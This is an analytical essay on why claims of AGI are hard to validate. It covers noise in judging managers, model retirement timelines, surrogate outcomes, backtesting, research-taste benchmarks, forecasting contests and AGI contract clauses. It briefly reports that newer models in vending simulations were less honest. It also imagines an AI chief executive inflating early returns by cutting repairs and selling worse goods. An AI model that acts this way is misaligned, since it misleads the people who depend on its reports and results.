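The time needed to detect a skilled CEO depends heavily on the size of the CEO effect, which is disputed. Suppose a CEO is one standard deviation better than average, or better than about 84% of CEOs, and all variation not due to CEOs counts as noise. If CEOs account for 5% of the variation in company results, detecting this one against a known benchmark takes nearly 120 firm-years. If they account for 15%, it takes about 35. Knowing what each firm normally earns would reduce both figures, because some of the noise consists of lasting differences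 between firms. Even so, a board relying on one company's results would often have to wait longer than the CEO's whole career.

### Hundreds of copies, the same wait

AI systems are easier to test this way than people, because a tester can put copies of the same AI chief executive in charge of hundreds of firms at once. The tester can also assign the copies to firms at random, so that boards' choices don't bias the comparison. Giving 222 shops $100,000 each, the amount Luna received, would cost about $22 million, which a large AI company could afford.

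The shops would have to be independent, however. If a recession or a change in fashion affects them all, so that their results have a correlation of just 0.1, then by the formula for effective sample size, 222 shops in one year provide only as much information as fewer than ten independent shops. Comparing them with human-run shops in the same streets would remove much of this problem, because both groups would go through the same recession, though it would require a larger sample. Shops run by copies of one model might also stock the same candles and compete with one another.

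With enough money and careful design, a tester could overcome the noise in premise 3, but not the delay. Suppose that a chief spends heavily on training staff, which lowers returns by 3 points in each of the first two years and raises them by 8 points in every year after that. If 10,000 copies of this chief each ran a firm for one year, the tester would measure a loss of 3 points, accurate to within about 0.6 points, and would be almost certain that an excellent chief was a bad one. Adding another 90,000 firms would make the tester more confident in this wrong conclusion. A chief who stopped maintaining the machines might raise first-year returns and pass. The tester would have to wait until the third year to see that year's results, and by then newer systems may have replaced the one on trial.

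All these calculations assume a fairly modest advantage of 5 points a year. If AI were a far better manager than any person, its advantage would take much less data to distinguish from noise. For an advantage of 30 points a year, the equation becomes 30 = 2.49 × 30/√N, and N is about 6. Against a known benchmark, six firms for one year would be enough, or one firm for six years. A comparison with human-run firms would take about 12 firm-years on each side.

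A large early gain is weak evidence of how a firm will do in later years. A chief executive can raise this year's return by 30 percentage points by selling the delivery vans, cancelling repairs and supplying worse goods under a trusted name. To rule this out, the tester has to keep the firms running until the missing vans, skipped repairs and lost goodwill would have hurt returns.

The objection also does not help with the claim that matters most for AGI, that a system matches people. A system exactly as good as human managers has no advantage to detect, so the tester has to show that it isn't much worse. With the same assumed noise, ruling out a shortfall of 5 points a year takes about 445 firm-years on each side, as many as detecting a 5-point advantage.

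## What waiting decades for results would and would not establish

A chief executive who spends heavily on training may look bad for two years and good from the third. Some work takes far longer to judge. Premise 4, that the answer would come too late to be useful, should be easiest to defend for such work.

| Work | When the result appears | Who could judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Founding a university | After the founders have left, perhaps 30 years on | Their successors, who never saw what other founders would have built |
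| Steering a pension fund | Over 60 years or more, from a member's first contribution to the last payment | Actuaries, who can estimate each year whether the fund has enough money, and eventually the pensioners |
| Raising a child | After 20 to 30 years | The grown child and the people around them |
| Setting a research programme | After 10 to 30 years | Other scientists, who may change their minds |
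| Planning a flood wall | After the first severe flood, if one comes | Engineers and the people behind the wall |

Early reviews of long-term research can be badly wrong. The University of Pennsylvania demoted the biochemist Katalin Karikó in 1995, when she was failing to win grants for her research on messenger RNA. She and Drew Weissman published their main discovery in 2005, and Covid-19 vaccines based on it arrived in 2020.

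Even a long wait may produce no result. Suppose a city wants a wall that will hold back all floods except those that come once in 1,000 years on average. An incompetent planner builds a lower wall, which a once-in-200-years flood would overtop. The chance that no such flood comes in 20 years is 0.995^20, or about 90%, so the bad wall would probably pass a 20-year trial.

### A trial that ends in 2046

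Suppose the city also sets up a pension fund in December 2026, puts Claude Fable 5.2 in charge and agrees to judge it in December 2046. A member who joins at 25 will then be 45, so even this trial will end long before their pension begins. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives 9 November 2027 as the earliest date Anthropic might retire it, about 11 months into the trial.

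Recent models have lasted little longer than that. The dates below show when each model was released and when its maker ends standard access for developers. They come from endoflife.date, a website that tracks how long software receives support.

| Model | Released | Access ends | Time in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | October 2026 | 3 years 7 months |
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | January 2026 | 1 year 10 months |
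| GPT-4o | May 2024 | January 2027 | 2 years 8 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 1 year 1 month |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 1 year 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | January 2027 | 1 year 2 months |

Newer models appear long before decades of results could be collected. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 three months after GPT-5 and, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT four months later. These dates suggest that progress is not slowing. If it did slow, companies would have less reason to replace their models, and a verdict that took ten years might still apply to a system in use.

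The city could insist on keeping Fable 5.2 throughout. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of released models for at least as long as the company exists. It does not promise to keep all of them running, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to their number. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, the city could run the fund on its own machines. The surrounding software is harder to preserve. OpenAI, for example, gave six months' notice that it would close its hosted service for running evaluations on 30 November 2026.

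If the city managed all this, it would learn in 2046 how a model from 2026 had run one fund. Medicine already has a mild form of this problem. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) analysed 11,628 publications on language models in healthcare. Among the randomised trials that named a model in their title or abstract, the median trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, and 62% tested a model family whose developer had stopped releasing new versions.

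Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the lag to the choice of model rather than the slowness of trials. Trials of model families still in development were no further behind than quicker kinds of study, though there were only 22 such trials. This is some evidence against premise 4 when waits are short. Researchers who choose a new model and finish within a year or so can report on something people still use, but no choice of model would help in a 20-year study.

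An old result can still be an accurate record of the system tested. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) argues that slow studies mislead only when their wording implies something about present systems. Such wording is common. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts it audited state their conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. A 2046 headline saying that AI cannot run a pension fund would make the same mistake if the model tested was 20 years old.

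A success would be more useful than a failure. If Fable 5.2 ran the fund well and every later model were at least as good at the work, the result would set a minimum level of performance for all of them. But someone would have to show that the later models were at least as good, and newer models do not improve in every respect. In Andon Labs' vending simulations, newer models were better organised but less honest than older ones, and dishonesty would be worrying in a model that manages pensions. The trial could also show which early measurements had predicted the late results, and that might help future testers.

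### Seventeen models, one set of accounts

The city could instead switch to each new model when the old one is retired. If each lasted 14 months, 17 models would have run the fund by 2046. The fund's results would then be evidence about how well Anthropic produces and replaces models.

If 17 AI models in succession managed a city's investments from 2026 to 2046, their combined record could be worth having. Cities already choose investment firms partly on long records, although many of the people who earned those records have left. But the combined record cannot confirm a claim made in 2026 that AGI has arrived, because that claim is about the systems of 2026. It may not be much evidence about the model in charge in 2046 either. If the third model bought a toll road and the eleventh sold it at a loss, the accounts would show the loss but not whether the purchase or the sale was the mistake.

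### One history

If the fund does well, the city still doesn't know how the fund would have done under someone else, or how much danger it was in. A manager who takes a 1% risk of ruin every year has an 82% chance of avoiding ruin for 20 years, and the accounts of a lucky reckless manager may look better than those of a careful one.

Human-run funds in other cities could serve as a control group for a while, but their managers would soon be asking AI systems for advice. By 2036, the trial would be comparing a ten-year-old model with people using the latest one. The testers could forbid the human managers to use AI until 2046, but the funds' pensioners might reasonably object to that restriction.

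All the funds would also operate during the same two decades. Between 1981 and 2020, the interest rate on ten-year American government bonds fell from about 15% to below 1%, which raised the price of existing bonds. A manager with no special skill could have had good results for a whole career by holding long-term bonds. In 2022 interest rates rose quickly and the same policy lost a great deal of money. Its earlier success had shown only that it worked while rates were falling. The next 20 years may differ more than usual from the last 20, since AI itself is likely to change what companies earn and how long people live.

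A survey of old funds would also mislead, because cities tend to close the funds that do badly. If 200 cities started AI-run pension funds and 10% of the remaining funds closed each year, about 24 would be left after 20 years. Those 24 would probably have good records, and someone who looked only at them might conclude that AI was excellent at running pension funds. A public register of all 200 would prevent this if somebody maintained it for the full 20 years.

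Even with better statistics, the city would have to let the system manage real pensions for 20 years before the trial showed whether it was competent. If human trustees can veto the system's decisions, the result will partly reflect their judgment, just as the staff of Andon Labs help to determine how well Luna's shop does. If nobody can overrule it, a mistake in the twelfth year could ruin thousands of people. The city could begin with a small fund, but success there might not carry over to a large one, which often can't sell its shares without moving the market.

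### Forecasts that somebody went back to check

Steering anything for decades requires some judgement about the distant future, and there is little evidence about how well people judge it. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for studies of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He was working for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that wanted to know how much to rely on such forecasts. He found only a few systematic evaluations, all with serious limitations. He then commissioned another, which was also hard to learn from.

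Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't specify how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Others are precise but hard to check. One from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the available sources had figures for other years. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and there was usually no simple baseline, such as extending the existing trend, to compare their forecasts with. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known exercises had gone back to check the forecasts. A 20-year trial could fail in all these ways unless the testers wrote down at the start what would count as success, who would measure it and what they would compare it with.

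Muehlhauser concluded that a proper experiment would mean waiting ten years or more for each result. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had already begun one as a sideline to a larger project. In 1988 and 1997 he had asked for forecasts up to 25 years ahead, the last of which came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the forecasts in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. They thank Muehlhauser for prodding them, without which the article might never have been written.

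The 13 participants in 1988 and the 34 in 1997 estimated how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated how likely borders were to change through war, negotiation or secession. Tetlock chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. Four people in the 1988 group and 11 in the 1997 group counted as nuclear experts, and nine in the 1997 group counted as experts on borders.

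The score for each forecast is the Brier score,

(f − x)²,

where f is the probability the forecaster gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Always answering 50% gives 0.25. In the averages below, the "base rate" forecast gives every country the same probability, equal to how often change turned out to happen, which nobody could have known at the time.

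| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status: experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear status: non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear status: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: non-experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Accuracy fell over longer periods, but the nuclear experts' forecasts were still useful at 25 years. On average, they gave a 72% chance to countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not. The non-experts gave 52% and 13%. Expertise made no difference to the accuracy of forecasts about borders. Some people can therefore make useful long-range forecasts on some subjects, but their credentials don't show which subjects.

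Tetlock and colleagues admit that the evidence is thin. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. Participants spent about a minute on each country, and 65% of all their answers were zero. History also can't be rerun to check whether forecasters judged the risks correctly. Those who saw little risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 scored well, but if the true risk had been 5% a year, there would still have been a 28% chance of 25 years without one.

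The wait was worthwhile because the findings are about human experts, and experts in 2022 presumably thought much like those in 1997. If a study of AI forecasters began today, we could not assume that its findings would still apply to the AI systems of 2051. The study would be safer than the pension trial, though, because a forecaster does not need to control anything.

### Fast workers and slow customers

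An AI system may do in an hour what takes a person a week, so perhaps it could finish 20 years of work much sooner, but it would still have to wait for other people. Suppose a project takes ten years, two spent working and eight waiting for customers, courts, planning inquiries or patients. If AI does the work 100 times as fast, the two years shrink to about a week, and the project still takes slightly more than eight years.

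Some of the waits would also get shorter. If customers let their own AI agents do the shopping, the effect of a price change might be clear in minutes. Better laboratory methods might show sooner whether a drug works. But following a child to age 18 would still take 18 years, and engineers would still have to wait for a severe coastal flood to see how their work holds up. Running many copies would make the results less noisy without shortening these waits.

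### How large is the slow remainder?

A stronger objection is that hardly anyone needs to wait decades to see how their work turned out. Most paid work gives results within months, if not hours. For example, a repaired boiler heats the house, invoices add up, or a parcel arrives. If a system matches people at all of this work, it may seem pedantic to withhold judgment because nobody has seen the long-term results of a pension fund it manages.

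A rough estimate supports the objection. Imagine a company of 1,000 people in which ten senior managers spend half their time on decisions that take over five years to judge, and earn five times as much as everyone else. Those decisions take up 0.5% of the company's working hours and 2.4% of its wages. A system could be hopeless at them and still outperform people at more than 97% of the work, measured by wages. Even if the true share were ten times as large, the remaining 76% would easily count as "most" work under OpenAI's charter, so the objection succeeds for that definition. A tester who measured work that can be judged quickly, and had an answer six months after a model's release, would typically have about eight more months to use it.

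The estimate assumes, however, that only senior managers do work whose results take years to appear. A lawyer can draft a contract in an afternoon, but the first serious dispute over it may come 12 years later. A programmer's shortcut may cause no trouble until somebody has to change the program. Graders can judge the early results of such work, but nobody seems to have measured how much they miss, and it could account for far more than 2.4% of wages.

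Hours and wages are also poor measures of what is at stake, because decisions that take up 0.5% of the working week can determine whether the rest of the work was worth doing. Suppose that a decision permanently raises a company's annual profits by a fixed amount, and that investors discount future money at 7% a year. Then 51% of the decision's present value (1/1.07^10) arrives after the first ten years, and about 26% arrives after 20 years. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because evidence about a decision can arrive before the money does. If a new factory has been busy for five years, it was probably a good idea.

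If artificial general intelligence means the ability to do everything people can do, the claim that a system has it remains unvalidated while even a small share of those activities is untested. That share may not be small, because it includes raising children, which takes up an enormous number of hours and can't be judged for decades.

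## Substitutes for waiting

A surrogate outcome is an early result that people measure in place of a later one that matters more. A baby's weight and a seven-year-old's reading score, for example, are early signs of how a child is doing, because nurses and teachers know roughly what became of earlier children with similar results. If surrogates worked for AI systems, a tester could find out within months how a system's decisions would turn out decades later. According to premise 5, nobody can fully validate such a substitute without waiting. Simulated companies have this problem, since only results from real firms could show that a simulator is right, but there are several other candidates.

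### Drugs that improved the wrong thing

In the 1980s, American doctors often prescribed drugs for irregular heartbeats to people who had survived a heart attack. Survivors with many extra heartbeats were more likely to die, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats. A doctor could see this on a monitor within days.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) counted deaths instead. It enrolled patients whose extra heartbeats had already been suppressed by a drug and randomly assigned each to that drug or a placebo. Debra Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that, after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%).

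The statistician Ross Prentice had published a criterion for a valid surrogate in 1989. Once we know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient had must tell us nothing more about the final outcome. In symbols,

P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S),

where W is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome. Extra heartbeats fail this criterion, because the drugs reduced them and still made patients more likely to die. The drugs could set off fatal rhythms of their own, which a count of extra beats did not reveal. A strong correlation between surrogate and outcome is therefore not enough.

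Blood pressure has a much better record. In trials of several classes of drug, patients whose blood pressure fell had fewer strokes, so a doctor can reasonably expect the same from a new drug that lowers it. But researchers had to wait for the strokes in those earlier trials before they could rely on blood pressure in later ones.

### The surrogate index

A single early result can easily miss something, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. Their method needs two sets of data. One is a set of older records with people's backgrounds (X), early results (S) and final outcomes (Y). The other is a new experiment, in which the researchers know who received the treatment but have only backgrounds and early results so far. From the older records they estimate

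index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

which is the average final outcome of people with early results s and background x. They then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment. If the treatment was assigned at random,

estimated long-term effect = average index of the treated − average index of the untreated.

The estimate is right if the early results together satisfy Prentice's criterion and the two datasets are comparable. The datasets are comparable if people with the same background and early results have the same later outcomes, on average, in both.

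Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, where 5,445 people took part, the programme raised average employment over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's final outcomes and tried to predict that gain from early results, using an index built from data on 13,725 people in three other places. With six quarters of data, the index gave an estimate of 6.1 points. Assuming that the average gain in those six quarters would last gave an estimate of 11.7 points.

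A year and a half of data had replaced nine years, but the comparability assumption failed when Athey and colleagues tested it. Employment among Riverside's participants was about 1.1 points lower than among people elsewhere with the same backgrounds and early results. The estimate may still have been accurate because a gap that is the same for treated and untreated people cancels out when one average is subtracted from the other. Without the comparability assumption, the six quarters of data were compatible with any effect from a loss of 7.6 points to a gain of 19.4.

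Athey and colleagues also prove that their assumptions have no testable implications when the final outcomes are missing from the experiment, which comes very close to proving premise 5 for this method. They could test the assumptions on GAIN only because somebody had already collected nine years of results.

They suggest building a library of indices that researchers have checked in many studies. If six quarters of data turn out to be enough for many job-training programmes, researchers could use the same index for the next one. This seems sensible as long as the next programme resembles the earlier ones.

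An AI manager may not resemble the human managers in the older records. Suppose a retail chain has twenty years of records on shops run by people. Each extra percentage point of customers who return in the first year goes with $3,000 more profit over ten years, and each extra point of staff who leave goes with $1,000 less profit. An AI manager raises the share of customers who return by 10 points and the share of staff who leave by 6 points, so the advantage estimated with the index is 10 × $3,000 − 6 × $1,000 = $24,000 per shop.

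However, human managers who win customers back also tend to have other good habits, such as noticing damp in the stockroom, training a deputy and paying suppliers on time, and some of the $3,000 comes from these habits. The AI may have won its customers back without them, by sending well-timed messages. If the habits account for half of the $3,000, the AI's true advantage is only $9,000, and if they account for nine-tenths, the AI loses the chain $3,000 per shop.

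Athey and colleagues show that failures of comparability do little harm when a treatment hardly changes the early results. This method would therefore be fairly safe for judging a system that ran a shop much as people do. The estimate is least reliable for a system with spectacular early results, which is probably the one the chain most wants to know about. Records of AI-run shops would be a better basis for the index, but nobody has ten years of them.

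### Starting in the past

Backtesting is another way to avoid waiting. The tester trains a model only on text from before a certain date, then asks it about what came later.

Demis Hassabis has proposed a famous version, the "Einstein test". The News International's *New AGI benchmark* quotes him as suggesting training a system with a knowledge cutoff of 1911 and seeing whether it can come up with general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. If it could, Hassabis would call it AGI. The system's answer would be easy to check, because astronomers already knew in 1911 that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, and general relativity accounts for the difference. But Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all human cognitive abilities, and a system could rediscover relativity while lacking others, such as the ability to notice that a colleague is upset.

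Nobody can give the Einstein test to GPT-6 Astra or any other current model, because they were all trained on text about relativity. The tester has to train a new model on old text, so the result is evidence about a training method. Several groups have built such models. In December 2025, Daniel Göttlich and colleagues announced Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models with knowledge cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. In 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. These models are small, and far less text survives from before 1911 than today's developers use. If such a model failed the test, the reason might be too little training text.

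Data scientists have long used a more modest version called out-of-time testing. A bank predicting which loans will go bad fits its model to records up to a certain date, then tests it on later loans. Hawkins (2025), in *Improving AGI Evaluation*, proposes doing the same with research. His example is the 2008 paper that introduced Bitcoin, which combined the work of many earlier researchers and needed no experiments. The tester would train a system only on material that predates the paper, give it the paper's references and see whether it could produce something equivalent.

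Hawkins also distinguishes tasks by how much the tester reveals. A tester can describe the problem and what the solution should include, name only the type of problem, or point to a general field and let the system find a problem. This matters for the Einstein test too, because a tester today knows that a new theory of gravity was needed, whereas a physicist who asked for one in 1911 would already have had an unusual insight.

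Knowledge from after the cutoff can leak in when, for example, a scanned Victorian book has a modern introduction or a web page has been updated but still shows an old date. A model may also have an unfair advantage without knowing how events turned out. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, tested models on past questions and could not rule out such an advantage for Claude Opus 5. The model's training ended closer to the dates in question, so it knew the news of the period better and could search more effectively.

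Repeated testing leaks information as well. Companies that build forecasting bots rerun them on old questions with snapshots of old data and keep the changes that help, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Suppose a company tries 200 versions on 100 yes-or-no questions, and each version would be right 60% of the time in the long run. If their errors are independent, the best version will probably score about 73%, but the company should expect it to score 60% on new questions.

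When testing for discoveries, a tester can rule out leakage by asking for something that nobody knows. Hall and Myers (2026) point out in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that AI is rapidly solving very complex open problems in mathematics. No model could have read the answers, so these solutions are better evidence of originality than rediscovering relativity would be. Backtesting has the special advantage that a tester can pose a question as of 1980 about how something will turn out by 2010, and check the answer at once.

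This works for forecasts but much less well for decisions. In 2000, the video rental chain Blockbuster turned down a chance to buy Netflix, then a small DVD-by-mail company, for $50 million. Ten years later Blockbuster was bankrupt. If a model trained on text up to 2000 advised Blockbuster to buy, we still couldn't be sure the advice was correct, because Blockbuster might have bought Netflix and closed it within two years. Historical records contain only the results of the choices people made, so a tester has to guess what the alternatives would have led to.

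There is an exception when the choices were made at random. If a chain had set prices in its shops by tossing coins, a tester could pick out the shops where the tosses matched the AI's advice and look at their profits. This is practical for one or two decisions. With 10 two-way decisions, only one shop in 1,024 would match all of the AI's choices, and with 20, about one in a million. Chief executives make more than 20 important decisions in a career, and very few of them decide at random.

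### Asking experts now

The simplest substitute for waiting is to ask people who know the field whether a plan is good, as grant committees and boards of directors often do. But their early judgment may not predict how the plan would turn out or, for an AI executive, whether the AI has good judgment of its own.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well AI models judge research proposals in AI safety. A Claude model wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test uses only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and for which the researchers were strongly confident in their preference. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of these pairs, while Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree on 77%.

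With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so Fable 5 may be only slightly better than a coin toss. It scored higher, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. If those 74 are among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models comparing two answers to the same question give too much weight to how closely each one answers it. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

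These results are a reason not to let such models choose between research proposals unsupervised. But TASTE measures agreement with experts, and nobody carried out the proposed research to see whether the experts were right. A score of 100% would therefore show only that a model can predict what busy experts prefer. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another only about 53% of the time, and the filtering removed most of the difficult cases. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *TASTE*, a reader estimates that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and objects that neither they nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

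*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scores research judgment by results instead. The model under test designs a series of experiments on a fixed problem, and a separate AI agent, the same for every model, writes the code and reports the results. A model that matches an expert's result using half as much computing is scored as twice as skilled. By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as good as the best human attempt (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost.

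Models look poor at research judgment on TASTE and better than experts on TasteVal. This may be partly because TasteVal is about designing experiments, while TASTE is closer to choosing what to work on. Hall and Myers compared AI with the published work of a leading political scientist and found that the newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. It is also possible that the models' choices in TASTE were better than the experts', though there is no particular reason to think so.

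Sherburn could use results because each run ended within 120 hours. To score the choice of a research programme in the same way, someone would have to carry out the programme. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* describes a benchmark with a faster measure, the rate at which a paper gains citations. Citation rate is another surrogate outcome, and Karikó and Weissman's 2005 paper on messenger RNA would have scored too low on it, because the paper attracted little attention for years.

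### From months to decades

Forecasting contests provide real outcomes after a fairly short wait. The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares its best professional forecasters with AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

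If the teams were equally good, a gap of 0.26 points or more would arise by chance more than nine times in ten. That does not prove they are equal, because the figures imply a margin of error of about six points either way. The professionals could still be ahead by nearly a third of their 2025 lead, or the bots could be ahead by almost as much. In the individual rankings, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten.

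AI does at least as well in other contests. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, Hindustan Times reports, and others came second and fifth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares models with superforecasters, the small group of people with the best forecasting records. Over a few months, then, the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people.

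It is much less clear how they would do over decades. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that Metaculus's questions are all short-term, which limits what anyone can conclude. The company has a commercial interest here because it sells forecasts by human superforecasters, but it is right about the questions. According to Metaculus, all 297 scored questions in the spring contest resolved by the end of May 2026.

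Some forecasting skill carries over to longer periods. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters were as good at distinguishing what would happen from what would not 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were 60 days ahead. But twenty years is about 24 times as long as 300 days. Tetlock's nuclear experts were still useful at 25 years, but his experts on borders were no better than anyone else.

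The bots' strengths may also matter less over longer periods. They can read a great deal of news quickly, which helps a lot with a question about next month but probably not much with one about 2046. On some questions they can also see a prediction market's price. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they were shown and that none demonstrably beat it. A bot can look skilful by copying the market, but it would have little to copy when forecasting what a pension fund will be worth in twenty years, because few people trade on such questions.

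Even a fair long-range contest would need human forecasts for comparison. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise, so a score is meaningful only when compared with other people's scores on the same questions. Hardly any human scores exist for forecasts made 25 years ahead.

### How people get the job

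People become chief executives, judges and surgeons without first showing decades of results, so it may seem unfair to demand more from an AI system.

Employers have some evidence about how well their selection methods work. In a 2022 review of it, Paul Sackett, Charlene Zhang, Christopher Berry and Filip Lievens reported each method's validity as a correlation with job performance. This correlation can be converted into a more intuitive figure, the chance that the higher-scoring of two applicants is also the better worker. If scores and performance are both normally distributed and have correlation r, that chance is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

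| Method | Correlation with performance | Chance that the higher scorer is the better worker |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.40 | 63% |
| Sample of the work | 0.33 | 61% |
| Test of cognitive ability | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% |

In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same questions and the interviewers follow a scoring guide. It was the best method in the review, yet it would still pick the worse of two applicants more than a third of the time. Performance in these studies usually means a supervisor's rating, so they provide little evidence about how a decision works out in the long run. After about a century of research, psychologists are still revising their estimates of how well hiring methods predict performance. An influential 1998 review put the validity of cognitive ability tests at 0.51, but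 Sackett and colleagues argued that such estimates had overcorrected for the fact that researchers can observe only the people who got the job.

A few studies have followed people for much longer. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth began in the early 1970s, when the psychologist Julian Stanley gave 13-year-olds a mathematics exam designed for university applicants. David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and Harrison Kell reported in 2014 on 1,650 participants who had been in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning. About four decades after the exam, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university and 2.3% were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies, far more than one would expect in the general population.

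An exam that takes an hour or two at age 13 identified a group of 1,650 people that would produce about 38 top executives. This is remarkable, but the exam could not show which members of the group they would be. The study also counts people who reached the top of a company, some of whom may have run it badly.

The findings took forty years to collect, but they are still useful for children who take a similar exam today. Children in 2026 have much the same kind of brain as children in 1972, take as long to grow up, forget things in similar ways and mostly want similar things from life. Average scores on intelligence tests did rise by about three points per decade for much of the twentieth century, so psychologists had to keep adjusting the scale. But within each generation, people with higher scores still tended to do better at school and at work.

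Unlike children, copies of an AI model are identical, so whatever testers learn about one copy applies to every other copy in the same harness. Applying the finding to the next model is harder, because that model may have different training data, a different training method and a different memory system. Its early scores may also be higher than any on record, which would force testers to extrapolate beyond the observed range. And its developer may have trained it on tasks like those in the early measure, as can happen with any benchmark.

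A stable relation between early scores and later results may still exist. Testers could look for one by putting each new model in charge of a group of shops and comparing its early scores with the shops' profits a year later. If the same relation held for five models in a row, testers could reasonably rely on it for the sixth, at least for results after one year. This is the most convincing form of the objection to premise 5, because testers would have to wait only for the first few models and could then judge later ones early.

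Testers would have to wait much longer for results after twenty years. If they began testing one model in December 2026 and another every 14 months, the fifth trial would end in August 2051. They would then know how well early scores had predicted late results for models from 2026 to 2031, but they would still need a reason to think the models of 2051 were similar enough for the relation to hold.

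## How contracts, bets and public rules decide without full validation

Companies that sign a contract about AGI have to agree in advance on who will decide and what evidence will count, because they cannot wait until 2051 to find out who owes what. People who bet on AGI or write rules for it have to do the same.

| Mechanism | Who decides | On what evidence | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
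| OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, October 2025 | A panel of experts | Unpublished criteria | The parties disagree about the definition when billions depend on it |
| The Marcus–Brundage bet | Judges whom both sides accept | Ten tasks | The verdict turns on taste, or on one word |
| Metaculus questions | The website's staff | Written criteria | A system meets the criteria without being general, or the reverse |
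| The Turing-AGI Test | A judge | Several days of remote work | The judge picks unrepresentative work |
| OpenAI's proposed limits on AI | Nobody yet | How well a model predicts text, among other measurements | Developers adjust the score |

### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 in exchange for rights to technology that OpenAI developed before AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the arrangement from then on. The phrase "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter was too vague to settle a commercial dispute. In December 2024, The Information reported that a later agreement instead counted AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits.

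Accountants can check profits, but profits are a poor measure of competence. If two companies own identical systems, but one has no competitors and the other is in a price war, only the first might reach $100 billion in profits. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* similarly argues that economic value changes with demand even when the thing itself stays the same. The contract also reportedly required only the *ability* to generate the profits, and an accountant cannot check that ability.

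Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025). It had a financial incentive to do so, because AGI would essentially have ended its payments to Microsoft, which Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* puts at about 20% of revenue. Under the new agreement, which OpenAI (2025) summarised, an independent expert panel had to verify any declaration. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models through 2032 whether or not the panel verified AGI. But its revenue share would last only until the panel verified AGI, and its access to confidential research methods until then or 2030, whichever came first.

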